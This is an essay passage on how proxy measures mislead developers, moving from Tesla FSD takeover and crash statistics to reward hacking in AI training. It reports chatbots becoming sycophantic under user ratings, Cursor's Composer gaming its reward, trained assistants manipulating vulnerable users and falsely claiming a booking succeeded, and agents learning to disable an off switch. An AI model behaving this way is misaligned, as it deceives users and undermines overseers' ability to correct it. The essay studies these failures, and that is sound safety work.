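In the third case, which is harmless and probably common, interventions fall because the product has improved in ways that don't make the car less likely to hit something. Planned turns, lane changes and stops made up about 60% of Wang and Zhou's clips, so drivers will take over far less often if the system learns to make those manoeuvres itself. If Tesla let drivers choose which way round to park, the Teslarati writer who backs into his space would no longer take over to do so.

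A developer can't separate the three quantities using interventions alone. It also needs a count of failures that doesn't depend on the driver, for instance from reviewers who watch a random sample of ordinary driving. In the earlier example, drivers took over in 120 of the 200 stretches with a mistake, so *d* is 60%.

### Drivers watch less as the car improves

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people drove the same 25-minute urban commute in a simulator five times, with a day or two between drives. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed. An eye-tracking system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds out of any thirty.

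For 22 of the drivers, the car made no mistakes until about 19 minutes into the last drive. Then it did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign and continued towards a construction barrier 50 metres past the sign, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had just under six seconds between the sign and the barrier. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign. In eight of those cases the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, and two drivers hit the barrier.

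These drivers trusted the car more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time across the drives, but their individual glances away tended to get longer. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically. The warning system may have limited the total time drivers looked away without preventing longer glances.

The other 23 drivers had a car with known limits. Five times in each drive, for example at a difficult left turn or in heavy rain, it signalled them to take over and switched itself off four seconds later. They trusted it less, with an average score of 3.21 against 3.54. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering such limits also keeps drivers watching and improves their response to a failure. If so, a developer who removes frequent, harmless failures also makes drivers less alert to rare, dangerous ones.

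The experiment can't show that drivers became slower, because the failure happened only in the last drive. Most participants were also young men, and they knew that a crash in a simulator would hurt nobody. But the results are a reason for caution about relying on a gaze monitor, because most of the drivers reacted late even though the monitor followed the current UN rules.

*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* likewise states that the better the automation is, the worse people are at supervising it. In another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers with more trust in the automation devoted less attention to monitoring. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems look less at the road centre and at the places where danger is likely. Wang and Zhou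 cite an experiment in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing urgent was happening.

Koopman (2019), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a "valley of degraded supervision" for test drivers. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few minutes expects another one soon and stays alert. If mistakes become infrequent, she loses focus, although the car may still fail often enough to be dangerous. Her inattention stops mattering much only when failures are extremely rare. Koopman's curves are hypothetical, so they don't show where the valley lies or whether FSD is in it.

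Under the formula for missed failures, halving *F* makes the car and driver together safer only if the share of failures that the driver misses less than doubles. If drivers missed 20% before, the benefit is gone once they miss 40%. A 25-fold reduction in failures would make driving safer even if these drivers stopped catching failures altogether, because the missed share can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. But inattention can cancel out a larger improvement when drivers were catching more failures to begin with. If they missed only 1%, a 25-fold reduction would be fully offset once they missed 25%.

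### Faults that drivers like

For a fault that suits the driver, such as speeding, *d* is close to zero even if she is paying full attention.

A company could reduce interventions by making its cars speed. Suppose drivers override a law-abiding car three times per 1,000 miles because it is too slow. A new version drives 10 mph over the limit, and drivers override it only 0.5 times per 1,000 miles because it is too fast. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 35 mph in a 25 mph zone needs about twice the braking distance it would need at the limit. Following too closely or rolling through stop signs could also reduce interventions while making the car less safe.

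Speeding is one of the easier problems to solve. The car measures its own speed and usually has data on the speed limit, so the developer can count the miles driven over the limit even when the driver doesn't intervene.

### Cautious drivers leave

The average also depends on who is still using the system. Suppose 100 drivers cover the same mileage. Twenty of them are cautious and intervene 10 times per 1,000 miles, while the other 80 intervene twice. The average is

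(20 × 10 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 3.6.

The 20 cautious drivers then get tired of the car's driving and cancel their subscriptions. The average falls 44%, to 2.0, with no change to the software.

The effect on safety depends on why the 20 drivers intervened so often. If they were just nervous, the fleet now has many fewer needless takeovers. But if they were catching failures that the others overlooked, the remaining drivers miss a larger share of failures, and the developer has lost the drivers who were best at reporting them.

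The volunteer FSD tracker contains a little evidence of people leaving. Roth found a small number of testers who logged one critical disengagement on v14 and then stopped. Roth doesn't say how many there were, and they may have given up logging rather than FSD, but one would expect drivers to be more likely to quit after a fright. Attracting new users can have the opposite effect. Tesla did this by releasing v14.2 with a 30-day free trial for roughly 1.5 million cars, although beginners had little effect on the tracker's figures in that case.

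A driver can also stop using the system for part of a trip. If FSD always gets into the wrong lane at one junction, a commuter may take over there every morning for a month, then learn to switch it on only after the junction. She then intervenes one fewer time a day, and the error disappears from the data although nobody has fixed it.

Comparing the same drivers before and after an update removes the effect of new drivers joining, but not of drivers quitting, because those who quit have no record after the update. The developer would also have to publish how many drivers quit, how often they had intervened before quitting, and any change in where people use the system.

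### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California had the best-known public measure of this kind. Under rules from 2018, a company testing autonomous cars on the state's roads had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had been disengaged. Outsiders could divide the miles by the disengagements and compare companies. The rules did not cover FSD in customers' cars, because it is a Level 2 system. They also did not cover cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to charge passengers.

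Judging cars by how often their test drivers took over gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers. For example, two companies might test identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 10 times in 10,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car handles the situation, and they take over twice in the same distance. The second company's car appears to be five times better, though its drivers are exposing other people on the road to more risk. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier streets.

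It wasn't even clear what companies had to count as a disengagement. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a fairly narrow definition, in which a disengagement followed a detected failure or was necessary for safety. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If a test driver took over near a school as a precaution, that would count under the second definition but might not under the first. If companies read the rule differently, their figures weren't comparable even before anyone tried to improve them.

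The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had proposed to extend this kind of reporting. The industry jointly objected that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and asked for a count of system failures instead. The DMV agreed and concluded that disengagement reports had not given "meaningful safety insights". Companies had an interest in dropping a number that embarrassed them, but they were right about its main weakness, which was its indirect connection with safety.

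The rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 end disengagement reports and require these instead:

| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it |
| Hard braking (testing permits only) | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
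| Mileage | All miles travelled |

Companies must also send crash reports to the DMV, whichever permit they hold. The braking rule is an improvement because the car's sensors can measure a hard stop without anyone deciding whether it was necessary. The rule also concerns a known problem, rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Still, a company could also lower its count of hard stops by making its cars brake less when they should brake.

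The old measure counted too much, but the new count of system failures may leave out some of the most useful takeovers. If a test driver stops a car from turning across the path of a van, the software may have planned a bad turn even though every sensor and computer was working normally. A company could report this as a failure, because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but it could also argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

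### Tesla's collision statistics

A collision doesn't depend on the driver's patience or taste, so it is a useful check on the intervention rate. Tesla Mag gives the comparison from Tesla's October 2026 report:

| Who or what is driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| A person, in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
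| A person, in a Tesla from before 2014 without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 |

On these figures, a Tesla with FSD on goes nine times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle and three times as far as a modern Tesla driven by a person.

The last row needs the most caution. Tesla says it makes the estimate by dividing the total mileage of all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. For minor collisions, it applies the ratio of minor to major collisions from manually driven Teslas, so the US figure for minor collisions is not based on a separate count of such collisions in other cars.

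### Which objections still apply

In an investigation republished by Carrier Management, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Some of their criticism concerns a July 2025 claim by Tesla's finance chief that a car on FSD was ten times safer. That figure combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025, so this objection no longer applies.

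Tesla's crash comparison does not match crashes by severity. Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag or another restraint deploys, but compares them with crashes that required a tow truck, many of which are milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the older comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's advantage shrank from about tenfold to about threefold. Tesla says it chose the database on towed vehicles because, of the three federal databases it considered, that one came closest to its own definition. However, the same database also records airbag deployments.

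Benedetti's correction comes largely from the federal data, so it should apply roughly to the current figures too. Dividing the ninefold advantage by three leaves one of about threefold. The correction would also put the average American vehicle at about 2 million miles per airbag crash, the same as a manually driven Tesla. Teslas are newer than the average vehicle, so that would be a poor result for them. Either the correction is too large or Tesla's safety features help less than expected.

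The US average is also a poor comparison because it includes many older vehicles. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and similar features since those older vehicles were built. A new car of almost any brand should therefore compare well with this average. This objection applies to both versions of Tesla's method.

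Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids both problems, and Tesla calls this its most statistically valid comparison. In his criticism of the November 2025 report, Koopman also argues that the relevant question is whether driving is safer with FSD on than off. He calculated an advantage of 1.8, apparently from the highway figures. The October 2026 figures give an advantage of about three for all roads together.

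Drivers choose when to turn on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). They may avoid it in heavy traffic or bad weather, and it can turn itself off in strong sun glare, leaving a person to drive in the more dangerous conditions. The people who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners in age, habits and where they live.

Road type alone could make FSD look safer than it is. Suppose a Tesla has one major collision per 5 million highway miles and one per 1.5 million miles elsewhere, whether FSD is on or off. If FSD does 60% of its miles on highways and people do 40% of theirs there, FSD will appear to go 24% further between collisions without preventing any. Even if people never drove on highways, FSD would appear to go only 1.7 times as far. With these assumptions, road type explains only part of the threefold gap. Differences between drivers, weather and particular streets could also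 contribute to the gap, and Tesla hasn't published the data needed to adjust for them.

### The five-second rule

Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at some point in the last five seconds before impact. In a letter to NHTSA that Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, Koopman and the Office of Senator Markey (2026) object that this window is too short, since NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds. When Teslas driven with FSD are compared with Teslas driven manually, a crash six seconds after FSD switched off counts against manual driving, so the short window lowers FSD's crash count and raises the manual one.

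Koopman argues that drivers can need more than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. If a driver is slow to take over, the crash still counts, because FSD is on while he hesitates. The five-second rule misses crashes where control changes early but the danger lasts. This can happen when FSD switches itself off and hands a problem to a driver who wasn't ready. Wang and Zhou's clips suggest that danger often lasts after the switch to manual control. They estimate that where the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead at the switch, about a quarter of the conflicts had not ended five seconds later. Very few of those conflicts would lead to a crash, though.

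The federal reports are a rough check. If many crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD switched off, the federal count should be clearly higher than Tesla's, but Motorhead's count of airbag crashes in those reports was lower. The two counts don't cover exactly the same systems and countries. The federal one also depends on Tesla reporting fully, and NHTSA has been investigating whether it does. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that the five-second rule excludes many crashes.

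### What the collision figures are worth

Tesla's measure has some strengths. Koopman credits the company with counting crashes regardless of who was to blame, which avoids many arguments about fault. The comparison between Teslas uses the same sensors and definition of a crash on both sides. Tesla also cites a federal estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the US average may leave out some human crashes that Tesla's sensors would have recorded. This would bias the comparison against FSD, although people probably do report most crashes that need a tow truck.

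The greater weakness is that nobody else can check the result. Tesla withholds details of its crashes from the public versions of the federal reports, and its own report has no separate figure for deaths. The two senators point out that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data. They asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim, and to require reports of incidents without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

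Waymo uses a better measure of safety than intervention counts. It compares how often its driverless cars crash with how often people crash in the same cities, adjusts for the kinds of road, and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. According to Koopman, Waymo claimed in 2025 that its cars had 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers did.

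Koopman's claim that nothing useful about FSD's safety can be concluded from Tesla's report seems slightly too strong. A threefold difference within one company's fleet is large, and neither road type nor the five-second rule seems able to produce it alone. But several smaller biases together might, and Koopman is right that a fair comparison could still show that driving with FSD is more dangerous than driving without it.

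### A crash rate for two drivers

Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD and the driver supervising it together. Suppose one system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its drivers catch 99% of them, while another makes 10 and its drivers catch 90%. Each has one uncaught mistake per million miles, so their crash rates could be identical. Without a driver, the first system would be ten times as dangerous as the second.

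Roth's estimate of one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles gives an idea of how much FSD's drivers may be contributing. At that rate, they make about 3,080 critical disengagements for every major collision in Tesla's October report. What would have happened without them depends on how many of those moments would have ended in a major collision:

| Critical disengagements that would have become major collisions | Miles per major collision without a driver |
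|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 190,000 |

The first figure is still more than twice that of a manually driven Tesla, and the last is far below even Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle. Nobody outside Tesla knows which row is closest to the truth. Roth's estimate is rough, and v15 may have changed the rate, but a supervised crash rate alone isn't enough to determine which row is closest. Tesla could narrow the range by replaying takeovers in its simulator and letting the software keep driving.

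In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, allow people to text while FSD was driving. Tesla had collected those statistics while requiring drivers to watch the road. If drivers who texted caught only 50% of dangerous mistakes instead of 99%, the first system in the example above would go from one uncaught mistake per million miles to 50.

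## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A fall in takeovers can mislead a developer who only counts them. Training a model to reduce takeovers makes this worse, because training favors any behavior that lowers the count. The same problem applies to thumbs-ups, accepted edits and every other proxy (a measurable stand-in for the developer's actual goal).

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer. Accurate ones get a thumbs-up 6% of the time, vague ones 3%, and flattering but wrong ones 9%. In each round, the developer trains the next version to imitate the answers that got a thumbs-up, so each kind becomes more or less common in proportion to its thumbs-up rate:

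| Round | Accurate | Vague | Flattering but wrong | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 54% | Under 0.1% | 46% | 7.4% |
| 15 | 14% | Under 0.1% | 86% | 8.6% |

Thumbs-ups looked like a good proxy when the developer chose them, since 81% went to accurate answers and under 2% to flattering ones. They worked well for four rounds, but by then few vague answers were left to replace, and the thumbs-up rate could rise further only if flattering answers replaced accurate ones. A developer who watched only that rate would see it rise steadily and have no reason to stop.

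This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. If the chatbot produces a few flattering answers by chance, training can reinforce them and make them more common, with no awareness of flattery needed.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on real users of versions of Meta's chatbot trained to attract more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-ups.

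They first trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then used the prediction as a reward, next to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each of three versions at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on the "Love" reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
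|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so in reply after reply, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful. Their replies didn't get longer, because the reward hardly favoured length, as the researchers had checked beforehand.

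Han and colleagues consider the middle version a healthy balance and saw no obvious reward hacking in it, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. The stronger version's 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, while the loss of helpfulness could affect the response to any prompt.

The correlation of 0.95 did not protect against this, because none of the ten versions used to calculate it had been trained directly on hearts. Users did give more hearts, as predicted. But the link between hearts and useful answers was weaker, and the correlation had not measured it.

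Training for hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when it should refuse, so the predictor scored valid refusals too low. Filtering such examples out of the predictor's training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both trained versions.

### The GPT-4o update

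OpenAI discovered a similar problem only after release. By April 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined several changes, including ones involving memory, user feedback and fresher data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

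OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. The model flattered users and also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it. The company chose to go with the ratings despite the testers' doubts.

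The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training has made a model better at winning thumbs-ups, users who try it will probably give it more of them, whatever their reasons.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

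In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much user ratings contributed.

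Some arithmetic shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the total reward gives user ratings a weight of *w* and the primary signal a weight of 1 − *w*. A flattering answer scores *a* less than an honest one on the primary signal and *b* more on ratings. It earns the higher total when

*w* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the threshold is 40%. If the developer raises *w* from 30% to 35%, honest answers still win. If instead memory makes the flattery more personal and raises *b* to 0.4, the threshold falls to 33%, and honest answers still win with *w* at 30%. With both changes, flattery wins, even though a developer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

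OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Press reports put more of the blame on management. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers and judged its success by how many people came back each day and week. An internal team reportedly warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overruled it. That warning is stronger than the vague unease in OpenAI's account. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from people other than the testers,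 but The Decoder's article doesn't make this clear.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI now also trains against sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

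These are large improvements, but they are OpenAI's own measurements. The company doesn't say whether the grader that scored the tests was independent of the one that provided the reward. If it wasn't, some of the improvement could come from answers that score well with that grader without being better.

OpenAI still trains on what users do. GPT-5 came with a router, a component that sends each question to either a faster or a slower model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

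In October 2025, OpenAI extended its tests to cover users who become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

Outside researchers have also found progress. A university study found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article of October 2026. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Neither result shows which training change was responsible.

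When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, by which time the company faced 13 lawsuits over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. One man, however, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had talked him out of suicide. Lawsuits and testimonials don't establish what the model caused, but the protests show that users can still strongly approve of a model after its developer has judged it unsafe.

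### Composer's two reward hacks

Coding agents can raise their reward without flattering anyone. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from the training of Cursor's Composer. In the first, Cursor used to discard any example that contained an invalid tool call (a command the agent uses to read a file or run a program), and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

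Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes it less likely. Cursor threw away examples with broken calls, so a broken call earned nothing and became more likely as honest attempts became rarer. Cursor Tab learned in the same way to show nothing when its suggestion would probably fail, which is what Cursor wanted. Cursor fixed the fault in Composer by counting broken calls as bad examples.

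In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions would have been useful, since an agent should ask when a request is unclear. But the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

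Cursor is partly right to argue that real users expose such cheating, since a programmer can see that an agent has asked a fourth question instead of fixing her code. However, Cursor caught the second hack "through monitoring", meaning that its staff were watching a statistic, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how it found the first. In both cases, the reward didn't reflect users' annoyance in a way that could correct the behaviour. For the broken calls, this was because Cursor had discarded the relevant examples.

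The two known cases also don't show that users expose every hack, because Cursor can describe only the ones it noticed. Real users probably make crude cheating harder to sustain, but the reward can still be wrong.

### Users who are easier to win over

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

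Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 30% of all users, vulnerable or not, while encouragement gets one from 80% of the vulnerable users and 5% of the rest. A chatbot that encourages everyone will get a thumbs-up from 6.5% of users. One that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sensible advice will get 31%, slightly more than the 30% it would get by giving everyone sensible advice. Training for approval therefore favours a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart, and in an A/B test that chatbot will look like a modest improvement.

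Standard tests for sycophancy did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than before training, presumably because the test questions lacked the details that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings and backfired in one. When its booking tool failed, a travel assistant at first learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Once the filter removed those lies, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip.

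This study was an early warning with clear limits. Other language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect didn't depend on the exact description. The trained models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later evidence from real users partly supports the findings. Meta's chatbot gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and users in an A/B test liked the GPT-4o update despite its faults. But the problem with Meta's chatbot was mostly needless goodbyes, and neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

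### Ratings from a few users

Some people give misleading ratings on purpose. Because most users rate almost no answers, a small group that rates many can have disproportionate influence. If ordinary users rate one answer in 1,000, a person who rates every answer counts for as much as 1,000 of them. Such a group could push a model towards a political slant or a harmful habit for everyone who uses it. Williams and colleagues point out that users could also do this unintentionally.

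A developer can limit how much any one account counts and look for sudden changes in the pattern of ratings. But a group may use many accounts, and some of the heaviest raters are sincere people who find real faults. Meta knew that some of its feedback was adversarial and kept it in the training data, partly to avoid introducing new biases by filtering. Corrupting a car's training data through takeovers would take more work, because someone has to drive to produce each false signal.

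### Learning to avoid the takeover

A car can't flatter its driver, but it could learn to avoid takeovers without making fewer mistakes. The argument has five premises:

1. Training lowers the score of behaviour that tends to lead to a takeover, as RLIF does by giving takeovers a negative reward.
2. Some behaviour makes a takeover less likely without making an error less likely. For example, the car might make its mistake so smoothly, or so late, that the driver doesn't react.
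3. The car sometimes behaves in this way by chance, so the training data includes examples of it.
4. The learning method gives that behaviour credit for the takeover that didn't happen.
5. Nothing else in the reward outweighs this credit.

If all five conditions hold, training will make the evasive behaviour more common, even if the car has no wish to stay in control and no idea what a driver is.

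The second premise is the easiest to accept, because drivers already overlook or tolerate faults such as speeding. Developers have the most influence over the fifth. Suppose that waiting at a junction leads to a takeover 3% of the time, because some drivers lose patience. Darting into a narrow gap leads to one only 1% of the time, because it is over before most drivers can react, but it adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.03 for waiting and 0.01 plus one ten-thousandth of the crash penalty for darting out. Training will favour waiting only if the crash penalty is more than 200.

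A sensible developer would give a crash a much larger penalty than that. But the penalty has an effect only if crashes appear in the data, and 1,000 recorded turns of this kind would include the 20 avoided takeovers but probably no crashes. The developer would therefore need a simulator, or a measure such as the distance to the nearest car, to penalise the risk of a crash.

### Safe interruptibility

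Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the learning method. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that agents using some methods can learn while people repeatedly interrupt them, without learning to avoid the interruptions.

In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted to keep it dry and didn't mean to discourage it from carrying boxes.

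Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their theory, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with another, such as stopping. The probability that the agent obeys starts below 1, so that it can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

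Two standard methods differ here because of one term. Both keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the next situation, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the next situation
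- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action that actually follows

If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa uses the low value of stopping to update its estimate for the previous action, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption has no lasting effect on what the robot learns.

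In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step without interruptions, or 1 at every step on a path where a person may force it into an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total values of the two paths are 1.8 and 2 if no one interrupts. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the value of the second path falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa's estimates include the effect of the interruptions, so it learns to choose the first path, while Q-learning still estimates the second at 2 and chooses it.

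Orseau and Armstrong also give a simple repair for Sarsa, in which the target is calculated with an action the agent itself would have chosen, even if a person forced a different one. Their proofs require, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which a car can't do on a public road. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, also notes that Q-learning is safely interruptible only under certain conditions on exploration. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether policy-search methods, which include the policy gradients Cursor uses, could easily be made safely interruptible.

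Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random:

| Method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
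| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with its own choices in the target | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the actual actions in the target | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of an agent and favour those with the highest total reward, however they get it. The methods that left the off switch alone did so because they ignored any interference with their actions, which is also why they failed to avoid the whisky. In a third test, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well when the supervisor simulated it but exploited a fault in the reward when it acted for real.

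Safe interruptibility would not solve the problem for a developer who penalises takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and excludes interruptions. If every takeover carries a penalty of 1, that penalty is part of *r*, so Q-learning will learn to avoid takeovers as well. An agent that ignores interruptions also can't learn from them, although a takeover often contains useful information about a mistake. The developer has to supply that information another way, such as with a label from a person who has watched the clip.

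It is unknown whether any deployed car has learned to avoid takeovers in this way. Langlois and Everitt's evidence comes from simplified simulations, and Tesla has not disclosed whether it penalises takeovers. The failures that former labellers described to Reuters, such as speeding and missed pedestrians, have simpler explanations. FSD can switch itself back on after what it classifies as an accidental disengagement, but Tesla announced this as a feature, not a habit that emerged in training. If a car did learn to avoid takeovers, the resulting fall in takeovers would look like an improvement to outsiders, particularly if drivers were also paying less attention.

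### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to test a model on something its reward doesn't include. For a chatbot, this could be whether it contradicts a user who is wrong, and for a car, how often it leaves narrow gaps or brakes late in ordinary driving. Such a test can stop the release of a model with good ratings. But it finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and it can miss even those, as when Williams and colleagues' models passed tests for the very fault they had. A test also becomes less independent if the developer trains on its score or keeps adjusting the model until it passes. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score as a reward may well have been worthwhile, but the company now needs a different test to check the result.

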